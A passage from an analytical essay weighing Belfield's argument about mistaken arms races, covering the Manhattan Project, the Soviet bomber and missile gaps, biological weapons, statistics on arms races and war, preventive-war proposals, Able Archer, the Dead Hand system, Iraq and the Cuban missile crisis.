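In June 1942, Germany's leaders decided against a similar effort, and Belfield gives three reasons. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. And Werner Heisenberg, the project's chief scientist, could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere. The last reason is a fear of the technology, but the other two might have been enough without it.

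Starting the race was therefore not a mistake. Germany was still considering a bomb when Szilárd wrote his letter and when Roosevelt gave his approval, and the Allied scientists could not have known that Germany would give up the following summer. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, a later version of Belfield's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, accepts that they were "surely right" to press ahead in 1942 given what they knew. In the arming game described earlier, a government that would be ruined if it alone held back should arm if it sees more than about a 1 per cent chance that its rival will, and nobody in 1942 could have been about 99 per cent sure that Hitler had no bomb programme.

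What happened after the mistake came to light is harder to defend. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the project so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a bomb. By his account in the profile *Joseph Rotblat*, he came to doubt that his work was justified but stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. In late 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their project long before, and he resigned. In an interview held by Digital Commonwealth, he says the American authorities nearly stopped him from leaving and told him not to discuss his reasons.

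According to Belfield, no other scientist resigned, although one of his readers points out that others at Los Alamos had access to the same information. Rotblat later wrote that some colleagues wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would shorten the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers. Others may have been too invested to stop. Some officials also had the Soviet Union in mind. The Independent reports that Rotblat overheard an American general say that subduing it was the bomb's real purpose. Fear of Germany was probably needed to start the project but not to finish it.

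Whether that fear made a catastrophe more likely depends on what would have happened without it. Belfield thinks the bomb might have arrived about a decade later, perhaps after Stalin's death in 1953, when international control would have had a better chance. The Soviet Union would also have had no Manhattan Project to spy on. This is plausible, though Belfield admits that some of it is speculation. But physicists in several countries had known since 1939 that a bomb might be possible, and a later bomb could have arrived during a Cold War crisis, before anyone had seen one destroy a city. The evidence that fear hastened the bomb is much stronger than the evidence that its earlier arrival increased the danger.

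### Five hundred bombers, then five hundred missiles

On 13 July 1955, American air attachés in Moscow watched 28 of the Soviet Union's new long-range Bison bombers fly past at an air show. US Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed. It estimated the factory's floor space, supposed that two shifts worked there and that output would rise with practice, and added a second factory that it expected the Soviets to build. The official 1956 forecast was that within four or five years the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States.

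Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of documents and essays, reprints a chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan explains how this forecast collapsed. CIA economists studied photographs of the bombers' tail numbers and found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was therefore making aircraft in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. Some analysts later wondered whether the same planes had flown past the attachés twice, but nobody has confirmed this.

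Belfield reports that the Soviet Union built only 93 of these bombers, while the American fleet grew to more than 2,500 aircraft. In June 1961, about when the 500 were due, American agencies counted about 150 Soviet heavy bombers and tankers of all types, according to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

The Air Force was still defending its bomber figure in 1957, when the Soviet Union successfully tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August and launched Sputnik in October. On 7 November the Gaither Report, by a panel of outside advisers to President Eisenhower, warned of a missile gap. Five days later the intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. Kaplan found no solid evidence behind this number; the Air Force had essentially reused its bomber figure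 for ICBMs.

Kaplan argues that the analysts reasoned backwards from an assumption that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy America's forces and cities in one attack. They worked out that this would take about 500 bombers and looked for signs that the Soviets were building them. When the bombers failed to appear, the analysts kept the assumption but predicted a different weapon. The forecasts in the table come from successive joint estimates, and the last column comes from later analysis of the whole Soviet programme.

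| Soviet ICBM launchers | Forecast of February 1960 | Air Force view, February 1960 | Estimate of June 1961 | Estimate of September 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | | | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 10–25 (for September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

The table also corrects a detail in Belfield's essay. Quoting Ellsberg, he writes that the estimate of 7 June 1961 found "exactly four" Soviet ICBMs, against about forty American ones. Four is the right number, but the agencies' June estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers. The Army and Navy thought there were only "a few". In early September, *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor* (Cabell, 1961), a CIA paper for the president, called the June figure "probably too high".

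The estimate that ended the supposed missile gap, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), followed on 21 September, and the State Department has since published it. In it, the agencies put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. They thought Plesetsk, the one operational site they suspected, might have as few as two. The Air Force still believed there were about 50, partly because it thought Soviet foreign policy was too aggressive for a country with so few.

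### What fear added to budgets and elections

Many people had something to gain from a missile gap. The Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles. Thomas Lanphier, an assistant to the president of Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington was a former secretary of the Air Force who hoped to become president. John F. Kennedy then made the gap a major element of his 1960 campaign, as his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recalled in an interview held by the National Security Archive.

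Lanphier's argument shows how someone can keep believing a forecast despite evidence against it. By August 1958 the CIA had counted six Soviet ICBM tests. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for use, so the Soviets could hardly have a hundred in service within a year or two, as forecast. Lanphier agreed that the test count and the forecast could not both be right, but concluded that the count was wrong. The CIA looked into his claim and found nothing to support it.

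An estimate could be self-interested and still be right, however. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so low estimates of the Soviet missile force suited them, and theirs were the most accurate. McNamara told WGBH, in *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, that the Air Force had misread scarce information without meaning to mislead anyone.

The analysts at RAND seem to have been sincerely afraid. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer there, and he and a colleague declined to join the generous pension scheme because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. The analysts thought they were preventing nuclear war by ensuring that a surprise attack could not succeed. RAND depended on the Air Force for money and, after 1958, for estimates of Soviet strength. When its analysts tested their conclusions against assumptions they considered cautious,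 they used figures of 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, unaware that some intelligence agencies expected only 50.

Some people had reason to exaggerate Soviet strength, out of ambition or to protect their budgets, and fear made others more willing to believe them. Eisenhower was harder to persuade because he had asked an aide to find out what became of the bomber gap and learned how much of it had rested on guesses about Soviet factories. He resisted pressure over the supposed missile gap that followed.

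Belfield estimates that the scare brought forward American ICBMs by about five years. Kaplan's figures make that doubtful. When the forecast of 500 Soviet ICBMs appeared in November 1957, the United States already planned to have 24 Atlas missiles by 1960 and 65 by 1961, so the forty or so it had in 1961 did not exceed its existing plans. Bird and Bird credit the Soviet successes of 1957 with new or faster funding for about a dozen American weapons programmes, but those successes, the ICBM test and Sputnik, were real. The false forecasts probably did more to enlarge the later force than to speed up the first missiles.

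Alarm about Soviet missiles was reasonable in 1957, when the Soviet Union had been the first to test an ICBM and was concealing how few it was building. It became less reasonable each year as tests remained few and nobody could find a launch site. By August 1959, a panel of outside experts had told the CIA that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace. Proving that no large force existed was harder, because the missiles might have been somewhere nobody had looked. That proof required satellites, the first of which brought back more usable photographs in August 1960 than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes.

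### After the gap closed

McNamara (1967) listed 1,000 land-based Minuteman launchers and 656 submarine-based Polaris launchers in his speech *Mutual Deterrence*. Nearly all of them had entered service after the September 1961 estimate, so a mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was already ahead cannot explain why the United States kept building.

Fear of a future Soviet lead might explain the American build-up. In September 1961, the agencies still thought that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers within a few years. Ellsberg, by contrast, concluded from the tiny existing force that the Soviet leaders could not be the new Hitlers he had imagined, because a government bent on world conquest would have used its early start to build enough missiles for a disarming attack. But according to the September estimate, the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and the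 leaders had decided to wait for a better one. By October 1972, the Soviet Union had 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to a declassified estimate posted by The Black Vault. The Americans had been wrong about when a large Soviet force would come, though their own build-up may have helped to cause it.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also helped create the fear. In February 1959 he announced that ICBMs were in mass production, and he later compared them to sausages coming off a line. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported in 1961 that this was a bluff. Khrushchev hoped to win concessions by seeming dangerous, but he also gave the people in Washington who wanted more missiles their best argument.

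In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, publicly revealed that the United States knew it was ahead. Belfield thinks the speech humiliated Khrushchev, prompted the Soviet test, nine days later, of the largest bomb ever exploded, and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. But Cabell's paper had warned more than six weeks before the speech that Moscow might test a far more powerful bomb to strengthen its image, so Moscow probably had other reasons for the test.

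The effect on the risk of war is mixed. The Bulletin article argues that the race hastened a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. But the fear also led to missiles in hardened silos and on hidden submarines. These can survive a first strike, which makes a surprise attack less tempting and gives both sides less reason to fire in a hurry. A smaller arsenal of a hundred exposed missiles might have been more dangerous.

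### The rival who had already stopped

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, and his administration destroyed the American stocks and closed the programme. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. According to Belfield, the Soviets ran it at least partly because they believed the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat too.

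If so, this was the least excusable of the mistaken arms races, because the United States had publicly withdrawn. But the convention provided for no inspections that could show whether a government had kept its promise to disarm. Officials who were hiding their own laboratories may have found it easy to imagine that the Americans were doing the same.

However, Belfield gives no source for what Soviet leaders believed, and the same behaviour has other explanations. A government may cheat because it trusts its rival to comply and wants to be the only one armed. In a reply to a reader, Belfield describes a powerful Soviet lobby of officials, officers and managers with a stake in the programme's growth. They would have accused the Americans of cheating whether they believed it or not. Having more germs also gave little protection against an American germ attack, which Soviet nuclear weapons could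 already deter. Private records of leaders discussing American intentions, with no need to justify themselves, would help settle how much fear mattered.

Another reader of the essay suggests that warnings about the technology itself may have backfired in Japan. According to this reader, Japan began its biological weapons programme because Westerners were writing about the dangers of germ warfare and the need to ban it, which led the Japanese to assume that Western governments had programmes of their own. Japan went on to develop and test such weapons on a huge scale in China. If the story is right, efforts like the Geneva Protocol of 1925 restrained some governments but gave Japan the idea. The reader offers no evidence for it, though, and a government planning to conquer its neighbours had other reasons to want new weapons.

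### Did the two sides drive each other?

McNamara drew a general theory from the missile gap. In a September 1967 speech, released by the U.S. Department of Defense as *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he described a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon". If the United States built a heavy missile defence, the Soviets would build more missiles to overwhelm it, and neither side would be safer. He explained that caution can feed this process because a defence secretary has to plan for the "worst plausible case". If each side does this, each will build more than the other's actual plans require.

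McNamara understood the theory well, yet in the same speech he announced a limited missile defence, ostensibly against China. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) calls the speech "deeply conflicted" and traces the contradiction to bureaucratic and domestic politics.

The best-known attack on the theory came from Albert Wohlstetter, whose studies at RAND in the 1950s had warned that Soviet missiles could destroy American bombers on the ground. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974), he tested the claim that Washington always overestimates Soviet forces. He compared 51 long-range forecasts from the defence secretaries' annual statements between 1962 and 1972 with what the Soviet Union deployed. The middle of the forecast range was too high only twice, and even the top reached the true figure only nine times. For ICBMs, the middle of the range averaged 67 per cent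 of the actual number. When he excluded launchers already under construction, he found that the forecasts had predicted only about a third of the increase.

He also questioned whether exaggerated threats lead to larger forces. A threat can look so large that matching it seems pointless, and McNamara had argued against a heavy missile defence for that reason. American spending on strategic forces had fallen steeply from its 1956–1961 plateau, which is hard to reconcile with an endless spiral.

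Wohlstetter's numbers are good evidence that American forecasts did not always overestimate Soviet forces, but they have limits. They begin in 1962, just after the bomber and missile gaps, so they leave out the two scares that coincide with the spending plateau. The 51 forecasts are also not separate tests, since all eleven of those for ICBMs concern the same Soviet build-up. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, the Soviet threat seldom exceeded the intelligence agencies' worst case over twenty years, and officials tended to treat the worst case as the probable one. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, describes projections in the 1970s of as many as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, far more than the Soviet Union deployed. The forecasts seem to have been too high at some times and too low at others.

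Even if the forecasts had been accurate, the two sides could still have been reacting to each other. Wohlstetter counted launchers and bombers, which left out one of the main American responses, putting several warheads on each missile. Paul C. Warnke, a former defence official, made a similar case in a reply, "Apes on a Treadmill". *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, by his grandson Paul S. Warnke (2019), recounts his argument that the Americans had answered the first Soviet missile defences with their own defences and multiple warheads, and that Moscow was now doing the same. Podvig's dates fit this account. The Soviet Union first deployed a multiple-warhead missile in 1974, when the Americans had almost completed their own deployment, and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year.

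If one country built a weapon after the other did, that does not prove it was reacting, because both might have adopted a useful invention as soon as they could. The record supports a modest version of McNamara's theory, in which particular weapons led to particular responses, often years later and influenced by budgets and domestic politics, but not the idea that each overestimate automatically produced a larger force on the other side.

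### Races that nobody ran

Belfield chose his cases because they were mistakes, so they cannot show how often races are mistaken. When a reader objected, he agreed, and explained that he wanted to offer a memorable cautionary tale and had not tried to find the overall pattern. He briefly mentions cases that point the other way. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but it took four. He also suggests that governments before the First World War may have judged their rivals correctly when they raced to build battleships.

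Arms races that were mistakes are easier to identify than cases where a government should have raced but didn't. A crash programme leaves factories, budgets and regretful participants, and Wohlstetter noted how many advocates of arms control had written confessions about their part in the missile gap. A government that doesn't race may suffer no visible harm, and then few people ask whether it took a foolish risk. American estimates put the first Soviet bomb later than it came, but the error did little obvious damage because the United States already had bombs. If Germany had built one while the Allies held back, the mistake would be well known, but a near miss of the same kind could easily go unrecorded.

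Overestimates and underestimates of a rival are not independent errors. Wohlstetter observes that American analysts first expected the Soviet ICBM tests to come later than they did, and that the inflated forecasts after Sputnik were partly a reaction to that surprise. He thinks embarrassment when those forecasts also proved wrong helped produce a decade of forecasts that were too low.

Underestimating the Soviet bomb programme had a similar after-effect. Keith Brewer, the head of naval intelligence, had worked on the American bomb, and for years after the Soviet test he refused to believe that the Soviets had built one. By 1960, according to Kaplan, his refusal had so damaged the Navy's reputation that hardly anyone at the CIA or in the Air Force took the Navy seriously when it correctly reported that the Soviet Union was building very few missiles.

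## Wars and near-wars begun from fear of attack

Few wars begin because a government believes that an enemy is about to attack it. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three such pre-emptive wars in the previous century: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt and Syria in 1967. He counted a war as pre-emptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. He excluded wars that a government started out of greed or because it feared what a rival might do in ten years' time.

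In *Striking First*, Betts (2003) attributes this rarity to uncertainty. An enemy that mobilises its army may be planning to attack or may only be frightened, and governments can seldom tell which. Most of them wait, as Schelling's calculating players do. Three in a century attacked out of fear, and Betts thinks only Israel was right to. In 1967 it had good evidence that its neighbours were preparing to attack, and it could not keep its reservists away from their jobs for long without risking economic collapse. China feared that American troops would attack it once they reached the Korean border, but Betts thinks they almost certainly would not have. In 1914, once one of the great powers began to mobilise, the others felt they had to follow, and the result was the First World War.

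Preventive wars, begun for fear that an enemy will grow stronger, are harder to count. Betts calls them common if one accepts the attackers' own reasons, since most countries that attack without an immediate provocation believe they are preventing something worse. To avoid relying on those reasons, Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, used databases that label some states "revisionist", meaning that they want to change the existing order. He assumed that a state content with that order would attack a revisionist one only out of fear. By this rule, between 19 and 33 per cent of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 were pre-emptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29 per cent, or about 23 wars.

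The frightened attackers had less than half the power of their targets, while revisionist attackers had at least twice the power of theirs. This fits the idea that fear drove weaker states to risk war. But Lindley's data cannot separate pre-emptive from preventive wars, and his rule misses revisionist states that were also afraid. German leaders in 1914, for example, had ambitions but also expected Russia to become too strong to defeat, and they overestimated how fast that would happen. Together, Reiter's count and Lindley's figures suggest that far more wars have begun from fear of a future threat than from fear of an imminent attack.

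### Do arms races end in war?

In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) studied serious disputes between major powers. For each dispute, he measured how fast each side had been arming beforehand and multiplied the two rates. Of the 28 disputes where the product was high, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the 71 where it was low.

Diehl (1983), in a reply also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, could not reproduce these results. One problem was that Wallace multiplied the two countries' rates of arming, so a country arming at a rate of 20 against a rival arming at 2 got the same score as two countries arming at 8 and 5. A build-up by one side could therefore be counted as a race. Wallace had also split each world war into many pairs of countries and counted every pair, including the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, so one war could support his theory many times. In Diehl's own count,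 the difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) tried several measures of an arms race on several sets of disputes and found a link with war every time. Leaving out the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. Many of the arms races that Wallace and Diehl had both counted as harmless were followed within five years by war between the same countries. Miller (2025) compares these results in a statistics lesson and adds a test using newer data on confrontations between established rivals.

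| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, one of several tests | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Later research supports a smaller gap than the enormous one Wallace reported, and its cause is still unclear. States that expect to fight each other arm first, so the arming may only reflect an accurate expectation of war. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) responded to Sample by calling for tests of whether the link between arming and war is direct, indirect or spurious. Sample later separated disputes between rivals from other disputes and still found the link, though other researchers dispute this. Territorial disputes may explain part of the pattern.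 *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, which extends the work to smaller states, found that these disputes were much more likely than others to escalate under almost all circumstances. It also found that mutual build-ups raised the chance of war between two major powers or two minor ones, but not between a major power and a minor one.

Even if arms races caused the whole gap, they would account for few wars. If the 95 disputes that followed a build-up had escalated at the same rate as the other disputes in Miller's data, about 8 would still have become wars. That leaves about 12 of the 200 wars that build-ups could have caused. Miller warns that the measure of build-ups is still provisional.

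All four counts also start from disputes, so they leave out any arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding one. Benmelech and Monteiro avoid this problem in *Military Spending and War* by comparing defence spending with armed conflict over 75 years. They find that higher spending has no effect on the risk of conflict in the short run and slightly reduces it in the long run, but makes wars much bloodier when they happen. For anyone worried about extinction, fewer but larger wars would be worse than more frequent, smaller ones.

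### Proposals to attack while the Soviet Union was weak

A government that answers a rival's growth by building up its own forces still lives with the danger. Preventive war, according to Military Strategy Magazine, "promises deliverance from that danger." From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and for some years afterwards it had far more of them than the Soviet Union. Some people in the West wanted to use that advantage before it disappeared.

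Time quotes the British philosopher Bertrand Russell as saying in November 1948 that the West must either fight and win a war against Russia "before she has the atom" or submit to Soviet rule. Scholars still argue about what he was recommending. Perkins (1994) holds that Russell called for war only if the Soviets did not accept international control of atomic energy. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, replies that Russell proposed a threat meant to prevent war, and that this isn't advocating preventive war.

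Perkins answered that the name hardly mattered, provided people understood that Russell thought the West ought to fight if the Soviets refused. I agree that this matters more for judging the danger, because such a threat leads to war if the other side does not give in, and Stalin had shown no sign of wanting international inspectors. Russell was less careful than his defenders. According to The Spectator (1996), when a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war against Soviet Russia, he said it was "entirely true" and that he did not repent of it.

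The Spectator reports that he gave up the idea only when it became known that the Soviets had the hydrogen bomb, while Time says he changed his mind soon after their first atomic test in 1949. Either way, his position changed with his estimate of what a war would do to his own side. Fear of the rival led him to threaten war while he thought the West could win, but once both sides could destroy each other, he became a leading campaigner for nuclear disarmament.

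John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and advised the American government on weapons, was blunter. He asked why people who proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow should not do it today, in a remark that Life magazine published after his death in 1957. Betts names Navy Secretary Francis Matthews, Senator John McClellan and Air Force General Orvil Anderson as supporters of an attack in the early 1950s. Many people at the time compared Stalin in 1950 to Hitler in 1936, and thought the lesson of the 1930s was to strike early.

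Presidents rejected preventive war. In September 1950, President Truman said in a broadcast that Americans did not believe in it, and the air force suspended Anderson. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the Pentagon, says that the proposals were never seriously considered, and suggests that the main reason was a strong moral aversion to starting wars. Betts thinks they were seriously considered at levels not far below the top, including in studies early in the Eisenhower administration. Eisenhower gave a more practical reason at a press conference in 1954, when he asked how anyone could call a war preventive if it left several cities in ruins. He objected out of fear of the war itself, which by then outweighed fear of the rival.

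Waiting instead of attacking turned out well for the United States in the Cold War. Stalin died in 1953. Some U.S. officials considered bombing China's nuclear sites in the 1960s, but within a decade President Nixon had made China a tacit ally. Betts treats this as proof that patience was wise, which is a little too strong, since the Cold War might have ended differently. His better argument is that a preventive attack makes war certain in order to avoid a war that is only possible.

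Betts also describes two attacks that may have encouraged what the attackers feared. Israel's invasion of the Sinai in 1956 did not weaken Egypt for long, and it embittered the Egyptians, which helped bring on the war of 1967. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, but within ten years Iraq had developed a way to enrich uranium, and Betts cannot tell whether the raid slowed the Iraqi programme or spurred it on. The best case for attacking first is 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland and France did not respond with war. Betts doubts that a French attack would have settled Germany's grievances, and nobody at the time thought that another war was inevitable.

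### RYaN and Able Archer

In 1981 the Soviet intelligence services began a programme called RYaN, after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", to look for signs that the West was preparing to strike. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that Moscow had asked for alarming signs, so he and his colleagues reported them without believing in them.

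Some historians believe that Soviet leaders came close to striking first in November 1983 because they wrongly thought a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for a real attack. During the exercise, staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) describes its imaginary war, in which fighting between proxies in Yemen, Syria and Iran drew in the superpowers and the Soviets took Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway.

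In a 1984 review, the CIA played down the danger, but in 1990 a panel that advises the president on intelligence concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), a research group that fought for twelve years to have the panel's report released, considers it proof that the scare was real. The panel relied partly on Gordievsky. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* lists other evidence from the report: Soviet forces raised their alert level, air traffic in the Soviet Union stopped, and the alert ended when the exercise did. The National Security Archive (2013) found at least four elements in Able Archer that earlier exercises had lacked, although sceptics have called the exercise routine.

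Miles's longer study, *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), disputes that there was a scare. It argues that RYaN was far from operational by November 1983, so it could hardly have persuaded the Kremlin that an attack was coming, and that the Warsaw Pact observers who followed the exercise were not alarmed. Some American intelligence reports at the time also judged that Soviet leaders did not expect a war soon, despite what their propaganda suggested.

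These accounts conflict less than their titles imply. A worried government may put its forces on alert as a precaution without any plan to attack, so the alert shows that some Soviet commanders took the exercise seriously but not that anyone was about to order a strike. Miles's evidence makes the idea of a near-launch hard to believe. It is weaker on what a few old and suspicious men in the Kremlin privately feared, because calm reports from observers do not reveal how leaders read them, and the Russian archives that might do so are closed. (President Reagan, at least, came to think that the Soviets were scared of the United States, and wanted to talk to them about it face to face.)

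The alert was still dangerous, because American commanders could have answered it with one of their own and given the Soviets real preparations to worry about. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* credits Leonard Perroots, an American general, with taking no action when he heard of the Soviet alert. It describes similar restraint on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a mistake and broke protocol by not informing his superiors. A frightened officer would have been more likely to believe the false alarm, though fear did not cause it.

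### The Dead Hand

Soviet planners also worried that a surprise attack might kill their leaders before they could order a response. In the 1970s the planners began to design a system, called Perimeter or the Dead Hand, to retaliate without the leaders. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) revealed the system to the American public and described a test on 13 November 1984, in which the Soviets fired two long-range missiles 40 minutes apart. American intelligence had tracked the missiles and noticed nothing unusual.

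Blair wrote that Perimeter could launch thousands of warheads automatically. According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, it was not fully automatic, and officials first had to switch it on in a crisis. It then used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions. If it detected an attack, it tried to contact the political and military leaders, and it determined that retaliation was due only if it could not reach them.

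Valery Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, who both worked on Perimeter, said its purpose was to restrain their own side. Zheleznyakov said it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads", according to a Wired account quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who hears that missiles are on the way has only minutes to decide what to do. If he waits and the warning is true, he may die before he can retaliate, so he has a reason to launch on a warning that may be false. If retaliation will happen even after his death, he can wait for the first explosion. In September 1983, such a system would have given Petrov's superiors a reason to hold their fire even if he had passed on the alarm.

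But the Dead Hand could also have done harm. It added another set of sensors and communication links that might fail together in the confusion of a crisis, and it took the decision to launch away from the leaders when nobody could consult them. Yarynich thought it "utter stupidity" to keep the system secret, West Hawaii Today (2012) reports, because it could not deter the Americans if they had never heard of it. It could still calm the Soviet leaders, who did know about it. On balance it may well have lowered the risk of a launch on a false alarm, but only if those leaders trusted it, and our evidence that they did comes from its designers. Yarynich came to fear an accidental or mistaken launch for as long as both countries kept their missiles ready to fire at short notice.

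### How much comfort the rarity of pre-emption gives

Reiter's count is reassuring about most crises, because governments have often feared an attack and nearly always waited. It is much weaker evidence about nuclear war, because none of his three wars began with one nuclear power attacking another, and there have been few serious crises between nuclear powers.

The long nuclear peace is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the world would still have had a 46 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. The record is therefore compatible with an annual risk of 1 per cent, which would add up to a 63 per cent chance of war over the next hundred years.

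Suppose that fear of an enemy strike adds a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly risk of nuclear war. After a century there would be a 90 per cent chance that this fear had caused no such war, and a historian counting wars would conclude that it was harmless. Yet if the war would kill a billion people, the added risk amounts to an average of a million deaths a year. These figures are invented, and fear of nuclear war may reduce the risk by more than fear of the enemy adds to it. But they show why a count of past wars cannot settle whether fear makes catastrophe more likely. The near misses of 1983 deserve attention even if Miles is right that most people have exaggerated them.

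### Iraq

The Bush administration called its invasion of Iraq in March 2003 pre-emptive. Iraq was not about to attack the United States, so by the usual definition the war was preventive rather than pre-emptive. American officials argued that Saddam Hussein was acquiring weapons of mass destruction, that he might give them to terrorists, and that he was too reckless for the threat of retaliation to deter him reliably. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme.

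Some scholars go further than Torres and think the administration knowingly inflated the threat. Jervis disagrees. In his view, Saddam had used chemical weapons against Iranians and Kurds, tried for decades to build a nuclear bomb and repeatedly obstructed the United Nations, so nearly everyone read scattered, ambiguous evidence as a sign that he was hiding something. Each explanation may be true of some officials, as was the case during the missile gap.

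Schweller argued in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that no democracy had ever started a preventive war against a rising challenger. The invasion of Iraq doesn't strictly refute him, because Iraq was too weak to count as a challenger to the United States. But it does show that elections and a free press are not enough to stop a preventive war against a weaker enemy.

Betts published his objections less than three weeks before the invasion. He pointed out that deterrence had already worked on Saddam. During the 1991 war, the United States warned him of dire consequences if he used weapons of mass destruction, and he did not use them, even as he suffered a humiliating defeat. He had invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990, but Betts argued that Washington had not tried to deter him in either case.

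The 2003 invasion of Iraq gave Saddam Hussein much less reason to hold back from using any weapons he had, because he was going to be overthrown anyway. If he had possessed the weapons that American leaders feared, attacking him would have been one of the most likely ways to make him use them. He did not have them, so this was never tested. North Korea's government has since cited Saddam's fate as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons, though it was trying to get them long before the invasion.

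## Times when fear of catastrophe led to restraint

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island. Two days into the blockade, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent him a private letter that compared the crisis to a knotted rope (Khrushchev, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*). The harder the two men pulled, the tighter the knot would get, until nobody could untie it and someone would have to cut it. Khrushchev offered to ship no more weapons, and suggested that Soviet military specialists would have no reason to stay in Cuba if Kennedy promised not to invade.

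Khrushchev wrote in the letter that he had armed Cuba only because an American attack constantly threatened it. By his account, then, he sent the missiles out of fear of the United States, and fear of war gave him a reason to remove them. He left out other motives, such as making up for the Soviet shortage of long-range missiles. He was also bargaining, and he insisted that the weapons were purely defensive, so his horror of war might have been a tactic.

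Khrushchev described the same horror after the crisis, when he had less to gain from it. In *The Cuban missile crisis* (Cousins, 1977), the American editor Norman Cousins recalls Khrushchev saying that he had asked his military advisers to assure him that standing firm would not kill 500 million people. They looked at him as if he were mad or a traitor. He said their concern was that the Chinese or the Albanians would accuse the Soviet Union of weakness. Khrushchev's story flatters him, but he did accept a public humiliation to end the crisis.

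In *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter*, Kennedy (1962) asked the Soviets first to stop work on the bases and disable the weapons under United Nations arrangements. In return, he would promise not to invade Cuba. He also privately agreed to withdraw American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) explains that he did so on condition that nobody presented this as a trade.

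Historians disagree about how much dread contributed. Serhii Plokhy, quoted in The American Scholar's *Nuclear Folly*, holds that there was no shooting war because both leaders "feared nuclear weapons and dreaded the very idea of their use." Theodore Voorhees, quoted by History News Network, thinks neither leader believed the dispute was worth even a conventional battle. These explanations overlap, since whether a dispute is worth a fight depends on how much harm the fight would do. But if Voorhees is right, the same dread might not have prevented a war over something that one side could not bear to lose.

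Fidel Castro drew a different conclusion from the danger. On the night of 26 October he wrote to Khrushchev that an American attack was almost certain within three days, and urged him, if the United States invaded, not to let it strike first with nuclear weapons. Jervis worried about this reasoning, in which a person who thinks war is inevitable comes to see a first strike as the lesser disaster. Khrushchev still thought he could prevent the war, and he refused.

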